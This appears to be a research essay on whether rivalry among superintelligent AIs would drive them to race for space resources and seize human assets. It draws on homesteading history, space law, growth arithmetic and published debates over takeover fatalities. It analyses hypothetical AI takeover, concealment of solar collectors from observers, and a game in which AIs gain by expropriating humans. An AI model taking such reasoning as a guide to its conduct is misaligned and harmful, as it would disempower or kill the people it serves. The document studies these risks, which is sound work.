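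The gap may not last, because a rival can spend money to close it. Bouckaert's example is a company that invests in research to catch up with a competitor that started earlier. If two AIs can both spend enough to reach the lowest cost, they will be equals again by the time they claim anything, and they will have spent the profit on catching up. They will then start hurrying well before the first claim, when they build factories and power plants.

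If the metal and energy needed for a claim halved every month instead of every year, a sole owner would wait about a year and equal rivals two months. The race would then bring the claim forward by less than a year. This could still matter a great deal to humans, because much of the AIs' industry might still be on Earth, and the AIs could turn to nearby human land for the large amounts of metal and energy that an early claim needs.

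### Homesteads and the Oklahoma land rushes

Under the Homestead Act of 1862, the US government gave land in the West to settlers who got there first. A family could claim 160 acres for about ten dollars and received full title after living on and farming the land for five years. By the time the programme ended in 1934, about 270 million acres had become private property. *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) criticized this way of giving out land because the rush to claim it used up part of its value.

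In *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, Allen and Leonard (2019) tested a version of Barzel's theory on more than 73,000 claims from five land rushes and one lottery. In a rush, the government opened an area at a set time and settlers raced on horses and in wagons to claim plots. They raced faster where the land was better and where racing was cheaper. Allen and Leonard inferred that spending on speed used up some of the land's value, as the theory predicts.

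The theory does not predict a race for every resource. Crowds at the Oklahoma land runs were smaller than legend has it, and when the government opened the Cheyenne and Arapaho lands, about four fifths of the area was still unclaimed at the end of the first day. In space, too, rivals would have more reason to race for Mercury or a rich asteroid close to Earth than for one of a million similar rocks further out.

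The way people acquired land may have had lasting effects. *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence* (Allen and Leonard, 2021) uses satellite data to show that homesteaded land is still put to less productive use than land the government sold for cash in the same period. Differences in land quality do not explain the gap.

Allen (1991), in *Homesteading and Property Rights*, answered the charge that the settlers' rush was wasteful by arguing that it gave the United States government control of the West. Others also claimed the territory, and settlers who lived on the land were a cheap way to hold it.

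This reply is a good defence of homesteading as a policy, but it gives no reason to expect less haste. The government wanted the land occupied quickly because it had rivals. An AI might similarly commit a lot of resources to an outpost on an asteroid, years before the asteroid was worth mining, to keep another AI away. The outpost could be worth those resources to that AI even if a sole owner would never build it.

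The later history is more worrying for humans. Allen and Leonard (2024) found in *Late Homesteading* that 63 percent of the homesteads in 16 western states dated from after 1895, when no army threatened the government's hold on the West. The threat by then was that a court might one day return land to Native tribes. The government had taken much of the land from them under treaties that it had imposed by force, altered on its own or never ratified. Once settlers had built farms there, a tribe that won its case could expect money but not the land.

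Allen and Leonard found late homesteading mostly on land that the government had taken from tribes, especially where a legal challenge was likely. The pattern fits their explanation, though it cannot show what officials intended. Bouckaert points out that the West was unowned under American law, but not necessarily in the view of the tribes who lived there. Humans could be in a similar position if competing AIs recognized each other's property but not ours, and the AIs' race to claim unowned resources would then include Earth.

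### What space law allows today

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body through claims of sovereignty, occupation or any other means. Governments disagree about how far this applies to extracted material. Under the US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, American citizens and companies own the resources they recover from an asteroid or the Moon, and may use or sell them. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body.

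The Artemis Accords support the same reading. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also agree to set up temporary "safety zones" around their operations, where others should coordinate with them before doing anything that might interfere. The Accords are not legally binding. The United States and seven other countries signed them in 2020, and many more have joined since, but China and Russia have not.

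On the American reading of the Outer Space Treaty, a miner owns the ore it has extracted but not the asteroid, much as a fisherman owns only the fish he has caught. Because the miner has no legal right to the ore it leaves behind, it has a reason to mine faster than an owner would. A safety zone reduces this incentive a little while work continues, but it also gives an advantage to whoever starts first at the best site.

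Companies that want orbits have an incentive to file early, because the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates the radio frequencies satellites use, generally gives priority to earlier filings. An operator normally loses its place if it doesn't start using a frequency within seven years. In January 2026, the rocket company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbiting data centres. A few days later, it announced that it had acquired xAI, which makes the Grok AI models. A company with its own rockets and its own AI would have lower costs than most competitors in a race for orbits or asteroids.

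Governments can enforce these rules against a company with offices, bank accounts and customers on Earth. Courts would have much less power over an AI with its own factories in space, and the rules would probably bind it only if other AIs were willing to enforce them.

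## How a small lead in growth becomes a large one

Even an AI that already owns every asteroid it wants, with nobody disputing its ownership, has a reason to turn its resources into more factories as soon as it can. If a rival's industry grows faster, the rival may one day be strong enough to take those asteroids or dictate what their owner does with them.

How much an AI has to fear depends on how growth turns a lead in time into a lead in size.

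### The arithmetic of leads

Suppose that two industries grow in the same way, but one of them started earlier by a time L. If both double in a time d, the leader is larger by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If both systems double in size every year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as large as the follower. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 8 times as large. The ratio stays the same for as long as both keep doubling at that rate.

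If growth keeps accelerating, the ratio widens. A simple formula for accelerating growth is

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times the current size, so an industry that is twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The figures below use k = 0.01, starting sizes of 2 and 1, and time in years.

| Year | Leader's size | Follower's size | Ratio |
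|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

In year 50 the formula gives the leader an infinite size, so real growth has to slow down before then.

The follower is on the same growth curve as the leader and always stays 50 years behind. The ratio of the leader's size to the follower's rises because the leader grows by a larger and larger factor every 50 years. If L is the follower's lag in years and R is the number of years left before the leader's curve reaches infinity, the ratio is 1 + L/R. In year 40, L is 50 and R is 10, so the leader is 6 times as large as the follower.

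A lead of a few months therefore matters little until growth is very fast. The next table shows how much a three-month lead matters at different speeds. The middle column applies if growth is still accelerating along the curve and the leader's next doubling takes the time shown. The last column applies if growth stops accelerating at that point and both industries settle at that speed.

| Doubling time | Ratio when the leader first reaches this speed | Ratio once both have settled at it |
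|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 month | 2.5 | 8 |
| 1 week | 7.5 | about 8,000 |

By the same arithmetic, a small but lasting cut in growth rate can set an AI back more than a larger one-time gift of factories. Growing from using all the sunlight that reaches Earth to using the Sun's whole output takes about 31 doublings. An AI that gives away a tenth of its factories at the start, and then grows as fast as its rival, ends up nine tenths as large. One that grows at a rate a tenth lower throughout falls about three doublings behind and ends up less than an eighth of its rival's size. Even a rate one percent lower leaves it about a fifth smaller.

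### Davidson's case for one country outgrowing the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. This would be an economic route to what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, one large enough to achieve complete world domination. The essay is about countries, but most of its argument applies to any rival with its own industry.

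Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do both the mental and the physical work of humans. A country could then use extra output to build more robots, whose labour would produce still more output. Better technology already feeds back into growth, and he thinks the two effects together would cause the acceleration, though he notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. If countries neither traded nor copied each other, the largest economy would pull away from the rest, as in the first table.

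Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded with each other, together they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc that wants to outgrow everyone else must therefore start with more than half of world output.

Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The American share is 25 percent, so it cannot rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between the two would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

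This gives AIs a reason to hurry even when none of them is ahead. If three equal AIs controlled all industry, any two that pooled their factories would start at 2 to 1 against the third, the same ratio as in the first table. Each of the three might want to grow quickly in case the other two joined forces.

Fear of setting a precedent might deter such alliances. In Davidson's example, 51 of 100 equally rich people could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and anyone who foresees this may prefer that nobody starts. He replies that some people would take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do. A shared ideology might also hold a bloc together, AI might let its members credibly promise never to split again, and within a single country the government could stop a breakaway group.

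He finds ideology and government the most convincing of these replies. Both are less convincing for rival AIs, which would have no government above them and might share no values. Unless AIs can bind themselves not to split, the fear of being shut out next should restrain them more than it restrains countries.

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would hurt, but if it cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, it would lose little by accepting a few weeks of slower growth to gain dominance.

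That reply holds only if the leader can replace what it used to buy. Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, debated this at length under the version of the essay posted on the forum LessWrong, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo argued that a company with superintelligent AI could work around ASML by stealing its data, buying it, or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson answered that the most valuable knowledge is on offline machines and in people's heads, and that rebuilding the factories would take months even with far better methods. If the leader is only six months ahead, ASML could refuse its terms and deal with the runner-up instead. This protects the followers only if replacing the supplier takes longer than the lead lasts.

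### How quickly followers could copy

Davidson considers copying the strongest objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because adopting a technology is easier than inventing it. He also cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose makers copied and improved on American training techniques. He thinks OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing its o1 model.

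A leader would have to give up a lot of revenue to stop its technology from spreading. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn more by selling their services to, say, German manufacturers than by keeping them at home. The first advanced robots might then come out of German factories and build the next generation there. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent that spread. He thinks the most likely way for this to happen is through an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

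Kokotajlo thinks followers would be too slow to benefit from copying the leader. If AI sped up the leader's progress a hundredfold, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that he saw no reason why AI would speed up invention more than imitation.

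The disagreement is largely about how good the followers' AI would be. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, the AI of a project six months behind the leader is still less capable than the best human researchers when the leader's AI has sped up progress a hundredfold. Davidson granted that a gap like this might make copying too slow. But he expects rapid improvement in AI software to run out eventually, which would let followers catch up on software before most of the factories were built. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial booms to overlap, so the leader would have more than half of the useful industry before its software lead faded.

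A calculation in Davidson's essay shows how fast that industry would have to grow. He imagines a company that controls the best AI, acquires a trillion dollars' worth of machinery, and has nine months before others catch up. The rest of the world has about 400 trillion dollars' worth of productive equipment and buildings. If the company's machinery doubled every month, it would be worth 512 trillion dollars after nine months. It would be worth only 1.7 trillion if it doubled every year, which is about the rate he expects just after AI can automate human work.

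After the exchange on LessWrong, Davidson raised his estimate of a company's chances, because the machinery could start doubling later, when the AI was much more capable. In the cases he found most plausible, the company had a lead of about six months, 250 billion dollars of machinery, and robots that doubled in about a month at first and then faster. Reaching 400 trillion dollars in that time would take between ten and eleven doublings, averaging about 17 days each. He would still bet against the company succeeding. The target might be lower than 400 trillion, since much of today's equipment may be of little use in a robot economy, but the calculation also assumes that the rest of the world builds nothing in the meantime.

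Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build. He found that the system's doubling time could be a matter of weeks. But power equipment is only part of an industrial base, and chips or precision machinery could take much longer to reproduce.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) puts both possibilities into one model. A leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Wider use produces data that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. RAND ran the model under many assumptions and found two patterns. In one, the lead fades because the follower copies the leader and capital is hard to move quickly. In the other, the feedback is strong enough for a modest lead to grow into extreme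 dominance, even if AI does not improve itself.

We cannot tell from the model which pattern the real world would follow, but rivals have a reason to hurry in either case. If leads fade, the leader should use its advantage before it is gone. If leads grow, the follower should act early, since RAND found that intervening helps a follower much more while the gap is still small.

A country can outgrow a rival without being able to dominate it. In another exchange that Davidson posted under his essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States cannot dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson answered that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable those weapons at some point. Until then, a nuclear-armed rival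 could tolerate a larger gap on Earth. But a threat of nuclear war might protect its own territory without being a credible way to stop someone else from mining an asteroid.

### Whether the larger rival gets more than its share of space

The second half of Davidson's essay is about unclaimed resources, mainly the Sun's energy. If each country claimed a share in proportion to its economy, going into space would leave the relative sizes of their economies unchanged, but it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country's better technology has given it 90 percent of world output. If everyone stays on Earth, technology eventually reaches its limits and the others catch up. If the leader claims 90 percent of the solar system before then, the others can copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy and materials.

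Davidson thinks it is plausible that the larger party would gain a disproportionate share of space, so that a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of the solar system. But he leaves the question open, and says other countries might resist if they saw this coming.

If two sides start at the same time and grow at the same steady rate until nothing is left to claim, the side that starts with 60 percent of the total still has 60 percent at the end. To reach 90 percent, it must grow from 1.5 times its rival's size to 9 times. That takes a head start of about 2.6 doublings, which is eleven weeks if industry doubles every month and more than two and a half years if it doubles every year.

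Accelerating growth could have the same effect without a head start. On the curve used earlier, a leader with 60 percent reaches 90 percent after four doublings, and going from the sunlight that reaches Earth to the Sun's full output takes about 31. But this happens only if each side's growth rate depends on its own size. If the smaller side can copy better machines from the larger one, or if both have reached the fastest speed at which machines can reproduce, the ratio between them stops widening. Growth would probably be closer to steady in the later stages of expansion into space, because both sides would have had many doublings in which to reach that limit.

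Rules for dividing up space would need to come early. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that restrictions on claiming space resources could take effect once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. If the space economy doubled every month and Earth's did not grow, it would overtake Earth's less than seven months after reaching that threshold.

### Stone's case for a first-mover advantage

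Jordan Stone, who works on space and AI, argues that moving first in space brings advantages beyond ordinary growth. He divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages: control of Earth, control of the solar system through a Dyson swarm, and control of the galaxy. Each stage leads to the next only if nobody wins it. He guesses that about 70 percent of the long-term outcome depends on the first stage, about 30 percent on the second, and almost nothing on the third.

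Expansion into the galaxy comes last because an actor that stays near the Sun can beat one that leaves early. Without a swarm, an early mission to another star would depend on slow rockets or on lasers left behind in the solar system. A rival with a growing swarm could interfere with those lasers and later send faster probes.

Stone overestimates the energy at stake, but correcting the figure does not weaken his argument. He says that 0.1 percent of a Dyson swarm would produce 700 million times as much energy as Earth, but 0.1 percent of the Sun's output is about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. 700 million would fit a complete swarm that turned a third of its sunlight into usable power. He also says that by the time an actor has 0.1 percent of a swarm, at least 80 percent of the time needed to build a full one has passed. This is about right, because only ten more doublings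 remain.

One advantage Stone sees for a first mover is that catching up is expensive. In his example, the first mover's collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five. If the first mover began with 500 million dollars, a rival that noticed after four years would have to spend 40 billion to match it. A large state could afford that, but Stone doubts that it could build and launch so much equipment in time.

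In those figures, the area roughly triples each year on average for four years but does not quite double in the fifth, so growth is not accelerating. If a follower started in year four with the same investment and tripled its area in its first year, the ratio would fall from 80 to 50. The follower would still be far behind, and the swarm might be finished before the gap closed, but its disadvantage would come from starting late and investing too little, as it would in any growing industry.

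Davidson raised a similar doubt in reply to Stone. He could not tell whether anything about the solar system itself favoured the first mover, or whether the argument was just about accelerating growth. He also suspected that Earth had enough room for growth to settle the contest before anyone built a swarm. Stone agreed that the two threats were similar, but pointed out that it might be possible to defend resources or block a rival's access to space.

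Concealment would be an advantage specific to space. Collectors would be so thin that telescopes on Earth could hardly see them edge-on, and a builder could work on the far side of the Sun or claim that it was only powering a mine. Stone gives this about a 20 percent chance of working, and then only briefly. Another reader objected that the project would need a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be very hard to hide. Sunlight would also warm the collectors, making them give off infrared radiation, so a rival with telescopes in several parts of the solar system would have a good chance of finding them. Still, a builder that doubled its capacity every month would grow eightfold during three months of secrecy.

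Stone's most distinctive argument is that one actor can shade another's collectors by building its own closer to the Sun. The other can respond by building closer still, and this can continue until the collectors overheat. A sheet that absorbs all the sunlight at Mercury's distance and radiates heat from both sides reaches about 530 kelvin. At a tenth of that distance it reaches about 1,680 kelvin, roughly the melting point of silicon.

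Shading could hurt the first mover as much as help it. A complete shell at half the distance from the Sun needs a quarter of the area, so a latecomer with more heat-resistant collectors could use a quarter of the material to block a finished swarm's light. Stone himself expects the best design to win. Shading therefore makes it harder for several owners to share the Sun safely, but it doesn't reliably favor the largest or earliest one. It could also endanger humans, because each new inner layer would block Earth's sunlight unless it left a gap.

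Kokotajlo objected to Stone's picture for another reason. Machines that can build a swarm in space can presumably also multiply on Earth, so everyone who has them will already be growing as fast as possible. He agreed that starting a year late would be decisive, so he expected nobody to wait that long. He compared such a delay to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Stone replied that a weaker country could still overtake a stronger one by moving into space first, while the others spent everything on surviving on Earth.

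If Kokotajlo is right, large gaps between rivals with the same technology would be rare, because each would put everything it could into growth while much of its industry was still on Earth.

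## When taking from humans buys an AI a lead over its rivals

Even an AI that was already growing as fast as it could might pull ahead of its rivals by seizing power stations, mines and chip factories from humans. The temptation would depend on how much time this saved.

### How much time human assets would save

Suppose an AI has an industrial base of size K, and humans own assets of size H that it could put to the same use. By seizing them, it jumps from K to K + H, a size that it would otherwise have reached only by growing. The number of doublings it skips is

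log2((K + H)/K)

Multiplying this number of doublings by the doubling time gives the time saved. If humans own as much as the AI does (H = K), the AI skips one doubling, which saves a month if its industry doubles monthly. If humans own three times as much, it skips two doublings. If they own a tenth as much, it skips about a seventh of one.

An AI that is the sole owner of the solar system gains almost nothing by starting to use it a month sooner. If it expects to use the solar system for ten billion years, the extra month adds less than a hundred-billionth to the total.

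For an AI with an equal rival, relative size matters more than time. If humans hold as many assets as each AI does, the AI that seizes the human assets becomes twice as large as its rival, and stays twice as large if both then grow at the same rate. If the two divide the solar system in proportion to their size, its share rises from half to two thirds.

A fight could make the division more lopsided. Economists who model conflict often assume that each side's share is proportional to its strength raised to some exponent. The higher the exponent, the more a small advantage counts. If strength is proportional to size and the exponent is four, an AI twice its rival's size gets 16 times as much as its rival, or 94 percent of the total. Nobody knows what the exponent would be for a conflict between superintelligences.

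Faster growth makes seizing human resources less attractive to a sole owner, but not to an AI with a rival. If industry doubled every week instead of every month, the sole owner would save only a week by doing so, but the AI with a rival would still end up with its two thirds.

### Why the temptation is greatest early

The lead an AI gains by taking human assets shrinks as the AI outgrows what humans own. The table shows an AI and an equal rival that both double in size every month while human assets stay constant.

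| Doublings since the AI's base equalled human assets | Time saved by seizing | Share of the solar system, in proportion to size | Share with the fourth power of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | 67% | 94% |
| 1 | 18 days | 60% | 84% |
| 3 | 5 days | 53% | 62% |
| 5 | 32 hours | 51% | 53% |
| 10 | 1 hour | 50.02% | 50.1% |

After ten doublings, the seizure saves about a thousandth of a doubling.

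An AI could also start out much smaller than the human economy. In Davidson's example, a company has a trillion dollars' worth of machinery and the rest of the world has 400 trillion dollars' worth. If the company's AI could use all of the world's machinery, seizing it would save more than eight doublings of the company's own stock. If only one percent were useful, seizing it would still save more than two. Ten doublings later, the company's own machinery would be worth about 1,000 trillion dollars, and seizing and using all of the world's would save only half a doubling.

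*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also argues that the main danger comes early. It says that AIs with even a slight regard for humans would probably let them survive, with few resources and no power, because this would take so little of what the AIs have once they are overwhelmingly strong. Most of the extinction risk therefore comes before they are that strong, a period the essay suggests could last longer than people usually expect.

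The gain fades only if AIs grow faster than human wealth does. If people owned factories that doubled as fast as the AI's own, H/K and the temptation would stay the same. Earth's rock could also become tempting again near the end of the expansion, but only to AIs that were short of rock. Two rivals that had divided Mercury, Venus and Mars equally would each have about a quarter of the rock in the four rocky planets, and one that then took Earth would have about three quarters.

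Seizure has costs, and these are probably also highest early on. Let e be the fraction of human assets that survives and proves useful, L the equipment that the AI loses in the fighting, and w the growing time that it loses to war and repairs. With a doubling time of d, the net gain in doublings is

log2((K + eH − L)/K) − w/d

Consider an example where K and H are each 100 and the doubling time is a month. If 90 percent of the assets survive, and the AI loses 5 units of equipment and a week of growth to the war, it gains about two thirds of a doubling. If only half survive, and it loses 20 units and two weeks, it ends up slightly behind where it would have been without seizing anything.

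The AI may also lose the benefit of human work. Suppose its industry would grow only 90% as fast without human workers. If a seizure immediately doubled the size of that industry, the AI would then lose a tenth of a doubling in the time its industry would otherwise have taken to double once, and the gain would be gone after ten such periods.

Early AIs would probably need people to run mines, ports and power grids, and would need governments to let them build. The most dangerous time for humans is therefore likely to come after robots can do this work but before the AIs' own resources far exceed what people own. That period could last less than a year if industry doubles every month.

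### When two AIs can both seize

During that period, two equal AIs, A and B, could face a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose that each AI has a base of 1, that human assets are also worth 1, and that each AI gets a share of the solar system in proportion to its size. An AI that seizes human assets loses the equivalent of five percentage points of the solar system in the process. If both seize, they split the human assets evenly. The table gives A's result first and B's second, in percentage points.

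| | B holds back | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 33, 62 |
| A seizes | 62, 33 | 45, 45 |

Whatever B does, A gets about 12 points more by seizing, and the same is true of B. If both seize, each ends up with 45 points instead of 50. Humans lose everything they own, and neither AI gains a lead over the other.

A slight preference for sparing humans would not prevent this. Even if A expected B to hold back, A would hold back too only if it valued humans' safety at about 12 points or more, nearly an eighth of the solar system. With the fourth power, the threshold would be 39 points. If A expected B to seize everything anyway, concern for humans would give A no reason to hold back, since its restraint would not save them.

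If seizure takes time and each AI can see what the other is doing, B could hold back unless A starts, and then race A for whatever is left. If A has taken a fraction q of the human assets before B reacts, and they split the rest, A ends up with 50 + 16.7q points, minus the five it loses by carrying out the seizure. A gains by moving first only if q is more than 0.3, so both AIs do better by waiting as long as each can react before the other has taken 30 percent. With the fourth power, each has to react before the other has taken about 8 percent.

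But an AI can misread what it observes. If it mistakes a rival's building project for the start of a seizure, it may begin a seizure of its own, and the rival will then respond to that.

Superintelligences might be able to observe each other's reasoning as well as each other's factories. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, by MIRI researchers, describes a tournament between programs that could read each other's source code before choosing a move. A program called FairBot cooperated only if it could prove that its opponent would cooperate. The researchers proved that any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if they're written in different programming languages. Two AIs that could do something similar might both hold back without needing to threaten each other.

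The rival AIs could also agree to divide human property between them. But that would give neither a lead over the other, so each would spare humans if it had even a slight preference for doing so, as a sole owner would.

Punishment could work too. If other AIs took more than 12 points from any AI that seized human assets, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Threatening to stop cooperating later would deter an AI less here than among users of a shared stock, because it needs to seize human assets only once. The punishers would have to act before the attacker's lead had grown, and each would have to accept falling behind a little. Humans might also weaken the attacker by moving their assets to a rival AI.

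### Harm from heat and crowding

An AI can make Earth unliveable through waste heat from its industry, even if it wants nothing that humans own. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If energy use doubled six times from that level, waste heat would be about one percent of the absorbed sunlight, which would eventually warm the planet by something like 2°C. After six or seven more doublings, waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight and could heat the top 70 metres of the ocean by more than 20°C in a year. At one doubling a month, industry would reach that point in just over a year.

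These figures apply to power from nuclear reactors, fusion or collectors in space. Solar panels on the ground add less heat because they mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway, but they take up land. An AI that covered farmland with panels and factories could starve people long before it made Earth too hot for them.

A sole owner could avoid most of this damage by moving heavy industry into space before Earth became too hot, even if the move delayed its growth by a month. For an AI with an equal rival that kept growing, the same delay would cut its share of the solar system from a half to a third, or to 6 percent if shares were proportional to the fourth power of size.

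This danger grows as AIs gain less from seizing human property. After ten doublings, that property would be almost worthless to an AI, but the planet would be close to lethal temperatures. A single considerate AI could not prevent this. If ten AIs of equal size shared Earth and one moved its factories into space, it would bear the full cost of moving but remove only a tenth of the heat. The others would soon add that much heat back as they grew.

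### The dispute over the price of sparing humans

Much of the argument about whether a superintelligence would kill humans concerns how little it would give up by sparing them. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives three reasons an AI that cared nothing about humans would destroy them. It could burn the living matter on Earth for energy. It could surround the Sun with collectors, which would block the sunlight. Humans who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could threaten the first.

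Even an AI with no current rivals could act on any of these three reasons, since the first two do not require rivals and the third requires only that one might emerge later. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the risks of advanced AI, replied that an AI could prevent a rival from emerging without killing anyone, because several superintelligent police for every human would take far less than a trillionth of its resources.

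Burning the biosphere would help an AI only early in the competition. Living things contain roughly 2 × 10²² joules, about 30 years of humanity's present energy use, but the Sun puts out that much in about 50 microseconds. An AI racing a rival while its factories are still on Earth might gain a great deal from that energy, but it would add almost nothing once the AI had a large swarm of solar collectors.

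Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the size of the solar system will not protect Earth. He compares the planet's share of sunlight, about 4.5 parts in ten billion, to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it. Yudkowsky also denies that comparative advantage would protect humans.

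He is right that an AI doesn't have a reason to give something up just because it would lose little by doing so. That argument applies equally to an AI with no rivals and an AI in a race. He brings in competition only to explain why some AI would want all the sunlight. He argues that if OpenAI built an unambitious AI and stopped there, Meta or another company would build a more ambitious one.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that it left out the drawbacks of taking people apart for their atoms. The AI would have to overcome their resistance and any laws or norms that protected them, and other AIs might stop trusting it. Of these drawbacks, only the loss of trust depends on there being other AIs, and it is a reason not to take from humans.

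Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the usual conclusion from Soares's argument. In a comment on Soares's essay, he estimated that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He guessed that keeping Earth liveable would delay its growth by closer to a month than a year. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference about humans, for or against them, would decide whether the AI killed them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people spend much more on aims such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in.

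Christiano thought that an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. He considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, since an AI might have to grow faster or take human resources to win. This argument applies only if the AI has rivals, because going a few days faster gains the AIs as a group almost nothing but could give one of them a much larger share.

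The value of a lead also depends on how fast the AIs grow. If two equal AIs double in size every month, a two-day lead raises the leader's share from 50 percent to only 51, or to about 55 if shares depend on the fourth power of size. If they double every day, the same lead makes the leader four times as large as its rival and gives it 80 percent. A few days are decisive only if growth is extraordinarily fast or the conflict strongly favours whoever is slightly ahead.

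Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because a single AI might quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, humans have less to fear from AIs rushing to get ahead of their rivals, but their fate depends entirely on what the winner values. He also doubted that a slight concern for humans would be enough to protect them, because an AI might satisfy it by replacing them with something similar that it liked better.

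In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects that about half of all people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, and he gives extinction a probability of about 25 percent. He thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial growth by less than a month and reduce their eventual resources by well under a billionth.

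How much the AIs give up depends on what they preserve. Leaving Earth intact requires more resources than keeping people in shelters, and storing them only as software requires the least, perhaps a trillionth of what is available. An AI with a slight motive to keep people alive might therefore still boil the oceans, keeping people in shelters or as software.

Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive would not be enough, so the chance that the motive exists and suffices is about 70 percent. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that do not want rapid growth, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity at 25 percent, including a 15 percent chance of extinction. He attributes most of the remaining deaths to the takeover itself, and a smaller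 number to AIs that want to kill people.

He gives three reasons why a slight motive might fail: rivalry, impatience, and irrational or careless behaviour. He does not divide the 20 percent among them, so we cannot tell from his estimates how much of the danger comes from rivals. He suggests that a slight motive may fail if the AI regards a month's delay as losing much more than one part in a million of the value at stake. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 per year would be far above that threshold, since it would regard a month's delay as losing about one part in 1,200.

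John Clark Levin thinks Greenblatt underestimates how hard people would fight. He argues that humans who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He expects either few deaths or almost complete extinction, and estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. His argument applies even to an AI without rivals, but an AI that was also fighting a rival would have less time to subdue people without killing them.

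The seizure game gives a rough estimate of how much more an AI would have to care about humans to spare them if it had a rival. Once human assets (H) are much smaller than the AI's own base (K), being the only one to seize them raises its share of the solar system by about H/(4K), if shares follow size. Suppose the AI loses nothing in the seizure itself and values sparing humans as much as a thousandth of the solar system, the level above which Greenblatt calls a motive large. It would still gain by seizing until its base was 250 times the size of human assets, about eight doublings after the two were equal. If it valued sparing them at only a billionth, it would gain by seizing until about 28 doublings after that point.

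At one doubling a month, humans would be in danger for eight months in the first case and for more than two years in the second. The effort and resources needed to take from humans would shorten both periods. An AI with no rivals would have spared humans from the start, whichever of the two motives it had.

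## When rivalry among AIs protects humans

Competition among AIs can also help humans. People are harder to rob if they can move to another AI's territory, and an AI that needs human help against a rival may offer something in return. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, a revision of his 2025 paper, makes the most detailed case for optimism. He works through four situations in which humans are progressively weaker.

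### Leaving a predatory AI

At the start, humans still have a government that can punish an AI for stealing their zinc. It can take the zinc back, fine the AI, or cut off its electricity and computing power. The threat works only if humans would carry it out, and they will do so only if they lose less from punishing the AI than from the theft. If humans lose 5 units by imposing a sanction, they will punish a theft of 10 units, but an AI that steals 1 unit at a time may get away with it.

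Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong AIs control the territory nearby. None of them can take from the others. Humans cannot stop the local AI from stealing, but they can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. He calls the result a "market for theft". The local AI may do better by skimming a little every year than by taking everything and driving the producers away.

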